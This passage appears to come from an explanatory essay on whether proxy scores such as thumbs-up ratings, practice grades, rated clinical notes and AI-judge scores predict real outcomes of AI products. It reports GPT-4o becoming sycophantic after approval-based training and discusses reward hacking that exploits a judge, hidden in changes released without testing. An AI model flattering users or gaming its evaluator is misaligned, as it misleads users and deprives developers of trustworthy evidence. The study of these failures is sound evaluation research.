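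OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. This was one of several changes in the update that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up ratings is poorly suited to catching this problem, because a model that has learned to win approval will do well on it. In its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

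OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

The case is good evidence that immediate approval can mislead a developer, but OpenAI published no measurements of how the update affected its users. The expert testers' unease may also have been less predictive than it looks. OpenAI does not report how often they felt the same way about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how many good updates the company would block if it always acted on their unease.

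### Practice scores and exam scores

Some trials of AI products have recorded both a near-term measure and a later result. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4 in mathematics lessons. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

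The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat window. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes in its instructions. Grades run from 0 to 1.

| | Practice problems | Exam |
|---|---|---|
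| Average grade without AI | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

GPT Base improved practice grades but worsened exam grades. Both effects were statistically significant, although given the standard error, the exam loss could be anywhere between 3% and 30%. Pupils with better grades the year before did better on both practice and exam, so the two measures are probably positively correlated across pupils, which would make this a case of the surrogate paradox.

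GPT Tutor's effect on exam scores was close to zero, and the estimate is precise enough that a gain of more than about 7% is unlikely. The 127% gain in practice scores therefore came with little or no learning that the exam could measure. The two tutors ranked in the same order in practice and on the exam, but students with either tutor outscored students without AI only during practice.

The likely reason is that a grade earned with GPT-4's help partly measures GPT-4. Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it this ten times for each problem, it was right 51% of the time. Its mistakes clearly lowered practice grades but had little clear effect on the matching exam problems, so Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils did worse on the exam mainly because they had used it as a crutch. A current model would rarely get such problems wrong,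 which would raise practice grades further without making pupils do more of the work.

Asking the pupils would not have revealed the problem, because those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. The exam came only minutes after the practice, so the trial did not measure how their mathematics changed over a year.

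A trial of Tutor CoPilot, which uses GPT-4 to advise human tutors during remote lessons, followed pupils to their end-of-year exams. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports that 66% of pupils whose tutors had the tool passed the tests for individual lessons, compared with 62% of other pupils, but that there was no significant gain in the end-of-year exams. The trial lasted only two months, and a four-point gain on lesson tests could easily become too small to detect in exam results that many other things affect. The exam results give no sign that the tool did harm.

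### Rated errors and patients' recovery

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training and a year's internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the record of a visit to GPT-4o as the clinician fills it in. The tool then shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician must read a red warning before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had given to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

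A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to about seven fewer affected visits per hundred. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

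The study was too small to tell whether the better ratings meant healthier patients. If one in ten of the averted treatment errors would have kept a patient unwell, averting them would lower the share of unwell patients by 0.7 percentage points. About 15,000 patients answered the call, and a comparison of that size would miss such a drop roughly four times in ten, or more often if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

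Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the visits. Its ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' ratings did, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors, so a developer who relied on an AI judge would have reported a larger benefit. The difference may arise because a language model rates notes more favourably when another model from the same company helped to improve them, but the study did not test this.

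A second trial at Penda measured patients' outcomes more carefully. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which experts judged from what had happened to each patient.

| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
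|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Diagnosis rated appropriate | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The interval includes the possibility of no effect, so the trial did not show that the tool either reduced or increased failures. The best estimate is about five fewer failures per thousand patients, consistent with the better ratings.

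Other results from the trial raise the possibility that the notes improved more than the care. Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or treatment for high blood pressure. But these comparisons are imprecise. The interval for correct antibiotic use, for example, runs from half to one and a half times the odds.

### Reading the notes or seeing the patient

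In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study in Kano, Nigeria, that can help separate better notes from better decisions. At two clinics, a community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's feedback. An on-site physician then independently examined and treated the same patient. Afterwards, the physician assessed both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic physicians who had never met the patients, also blinded, reviewed a subset of the notes.

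The feedback led health workers to change their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The academic reviewers rated the revised plans more favourably, but the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement. Laboratory tests showed that health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have come back negative, but added tests for urinary infections and anaemia that did come back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

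Abaluck and colleagues point out that a retrospective review mostly checks whether a record is consistent with itself. If the health worker never asked about a symptom, a consistent record can still lead to the wrong treatment. The language model works from the same incomplete record, so its advice can make a plan more consistent with the notes without making it better for the patient. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the physician had noted, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

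Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

The study does not show which plans would have made patients healthier, because the physicians treated everyone. But a developer can use its approach as a check before any outcome is known. For the business advisor, the developer could send some plans to a second supervisor who has studied the client independently. If training the advisor raises scores from supervisors who only read the plans, but not from those who know the client, the developer has a reason to doubt the improvement.

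### Calibrating an AI judge on an audit sample

Many developers now use a language model to judge another model's answers because it is cheap. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapt the surrogate index to this setting. They collect a small audit sample of true ratings from each new policy to test whether the earlier relationship between judge scores and true ratings still holds, rather than assuming surrogacy and comparability.

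The method starts with answers from an existing policy. The judge gives every answer a score $S$, and a random subset also gets an expensive rating $Y$. From this subset, the developer fits a curve $f(S,X)$ that predicts $Y$ from the score and from other features $X$, such as the answer's length. Including length helps because judges often overrate long answers. To evaluate a new policy $\pi$, the developer generates new answers, has the judge score them and averages the predictions. The error in that average is

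$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,Y - f(S,X)\,].$$

The right-hand side is the average difference between the true ratings and the predictions, which the developer can estimate from the audit sample. If it is clearly different from zero, the calibration has not carried over to the new policy, and the developer must fit a new curve or stop reporting a level for that policy.

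Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 true ratings for each policy. Suppose individual ratings differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 ratings, the average difference has a standard error of 0.02, so the test will usually catch an average error of 0.06 and usually miss one of 0.02. Passing the test rules out a large error, but two versions of a product may differ by less than an error the test would miss.

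The method was tested on 4,961 questions that people had put to chatbots. Five policies answered each question: a Llama model, a copy of it with a different random seed, a larger Llama model, the first model with different instructions, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano judged the answers, and ratings from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, were treated as the true ones.

Across all sample sizes, the calibrated scores ranked 94% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw scores. They ranked 99% correctly when all the questions were used and only 5% of the answers had true ratings, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 rate every answer. Calibration made much more difference to the estimated levels than to the rankings. Confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value, while those from the recommended method contained it about 95%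 of the time when the unhelpful policy was excluded.

The audit flagged that policy because its true ratings averaged 0.31 lower than the calibration predicted, a very large gap on a 0-to-1 scale. The other three new policies passed. The calibration was based on how the judge's scores related to GPT-5's ratings for ordinary answers, and that relationship did not hold for deliberately bad ones. A policy that has learned to exploit a judge could cause a similar failure, though this experiment did not train any policy on the judge's scores.

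The experiment's main limit is that the ratings it treated as true came from a stronger model. It shows that a cheaper model's scores can predict a more expensive model's scores, but not that either predicts what happens to users. If both models overrate confident answers, the audit won't detect the error. Landesberg and Narayan say that a company would normally use human raters or business results instead. They also ran a smaller experiment on programming problems, using automatic tests of the code as the standard. In that experiment, the audit detected that GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 0.065.

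The audit also checks only an average. If the judge overrates the advisor's plans for large firms by 0.3 and underrates an equal number of plans for small firms by 0.3, the errors cancel and the calibration passes. Checking the average separately for different score levels or user groups makes the test stricter but requires more true ratings.

### Whether better evaluations mean better results for users

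A company deciding whether to release a change needs to know whether a gain on its internal evaluation predicts a gain for users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) treats this as a question of trial-level surrogacy, with each product change treated like a clinical trial. Its running example is a customer-support agent. An AI judge evaluates whether the agent's replies are correct, and the outcome is whether the customer's problem stays solved for seven days without human help.

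Schultzberg proves that trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's surrogacy condition are independent, by constructing an example of each without the other. Let $\alpha_i$ be the effect of change $i$ on the score and $\beta_i$ its effect on the outcome, and let $Z$ be 1 for users who receive the change. In one example, $\alpha_i$ is either 1 or 2, a separate coin toss sets $\beta_i$ to 1 or −1, and within each experiment

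$$S = \alpha_i Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = \frac{\beta_i}{\alpha_i}\, S + \text{noise}.$$

The change affects $Y$ only through $S$, so the surrogacy condition holds in every experiment. But half of the changes that raise the score do harm, whether they raise it by 1 or by 2, so the size of the gain does not predict whether the next change will help.

In the other example, the score and the outcome respond equally to each change but have separate noise:

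$$S = \beta_i Z + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = \beta_i Z + \text{noise}.$$

In this case, a change's effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But an individual user's score is only a noisy sign of the change, so knowing $Z$ still helps to predict $Y$ once the score is known, and the surrogacy condition fails. To learn whether effects on the score predict effects on the outcome, a developer therefore has to study many past changes. Developers usually validate a judge by showing that it agrees with people about individual answers, but this does not settle the question either.

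Noise can make a good evaluation look poor. Suppose the true effects on the score have a variance of 4 and measurement adds 1, while the true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and measurement adds another 0.09. If the true $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is 0.6, the company will observe

$$\frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} \times 0.6 = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

Companies usually know how noisy their measurements are, so they can subtract the noise variances and recover an estimate close to 0.6. This correction fails if the judge scores the same conversations that the A/B test measures, because the errors in the two measurements are then correlated, as in the earlier platform experiments. In Schultzberg's simulations, an error correlation of 0.5 raised the corrected estimate from about 0.6 to 0.98.

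A biased judge can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones, but only 87% of good replies written in the new version's style. If the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65% with the new version, the judge's ratings will show a fall of 0.25 percentage points. Testing more replies would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. People need to label replies from both versions to reveal the bias.

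### When to release, test or drop a change

Schultzberg uses the estimated relationship to set a rule for which changes need an A/B test. The company chooses a risk it can accept, say 10%. It releases a change without an A/B test if the change has at most a 10% chance of failing to help users, drops it if it has at most a 10% chance of helping, and runs an A/B test on every other change.

In the running example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05 points. If effects are normally distributed, a change whose measured gain in score is $x$ has a predicted effect on the outcome of

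$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5),$$

and the true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216. At $x = 2.94$, the predicted effect is 0.277, which is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, so the chance that the change fails to help is 10%. The company can therefore release any change that gains at least 2.94 points. The table shows how the rule depends on $R^2_{\text{trial}}$.

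| True $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ | Gain needed for release | Released untested | Dropped untested | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

So even a very good evaluation replaces fewer than half of the experiments. The figures also assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. When Schultzberg estimated it from 100 simulated past changes and aimed for a 5% risk, the actual share of bad releases exceeded 5% in a fifth of the simulations. With 400 past changes, the share exceeded 5% in 6% of the simulations.

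The past changes must also be of the same kind as the next one. Suppose small edits to a model's instructions barely change the score or the outcome, while new models greatly improve both. Pooling the two kinds of change produces a strong correlation, even if the score doesn't predict the outcome within either kind. In one of Schultzberg's examples, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ is zero within each of two groups and 0.81 when they are combined.

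Schultzberg tried the method on headline experiments from the website Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ was only 0.023. Noise would have hidden only about a third of the true figure, so it does not explain the low value. The release rule required a gain of 134 points on a scale that ends at 100, so every headline had to go to an A/B test.

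This result is weak evidence about evaluations in general, because the judge rated clarity and the outcome was clicks, which a vague headline can attract. It does show that a precise evaluation can be nearly useless for predicting a particular outcome, and that the rule then prescribes experiments. Clicks may also be no better than clarity ratings as a guide to what readers want in the long run. The rule treats the A/B test as the truth, but in the GPT-4o case the A/B test was part of the problem. A company that applies the rule with thumbs-up ratings as the outcome will learn only how well its evaluation predicts those ratings.

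### Why drift becomes invisible

Once a company follows such a rule, it stops collecting outcomes for the changes it releases untested. In the running example, A/B tests continue only for changes that move the score by between −3.0 and +2.9 points. If large gains in score stop helping users, the remaining tests may not show it. Schultzberg proves that data from the tested range are compatible with any share of the releases above that range being harmful, from none to all.

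Reward hacking would cause harm in that unobserved range, because the rule allows the changes with the largest score gains to be released without a test. Monitoring the scores does not reveal the harm, because they keep improving.

The company can recover the missing evidence through random audits, in which it runs A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would otherwise have released untested. It then compares the results with the predicted average gain for users, which is 0.38 points in the example. The choice has to be random so that the audited changes represent all the untested releases. If staff audited only changes that looked suspicious, they could miss a problem among those that looked excellent. An audit need not delay a release, because the company can keep a small group of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

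Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, true gains in score beyond 2 points made the outcome worse. Without audits, the company released about 19 untested changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help users, although the release rule was supposed to limit failures to 10%. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of runs. When the company audited 40% of its untested releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically after three and a half periods, or about 27 audited changes.

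The delay matters more when outcomes take longer to arrive. The simulated company releases about six bad changes in each period after the link breaks. If users' results took another ten periods to arrive, it would release about 60 more before the audits could reveal the problem. For the business advisor, the developer would have to audit an earlier result than ten-year returns, such as first-year sales, which is itself a surrogate.
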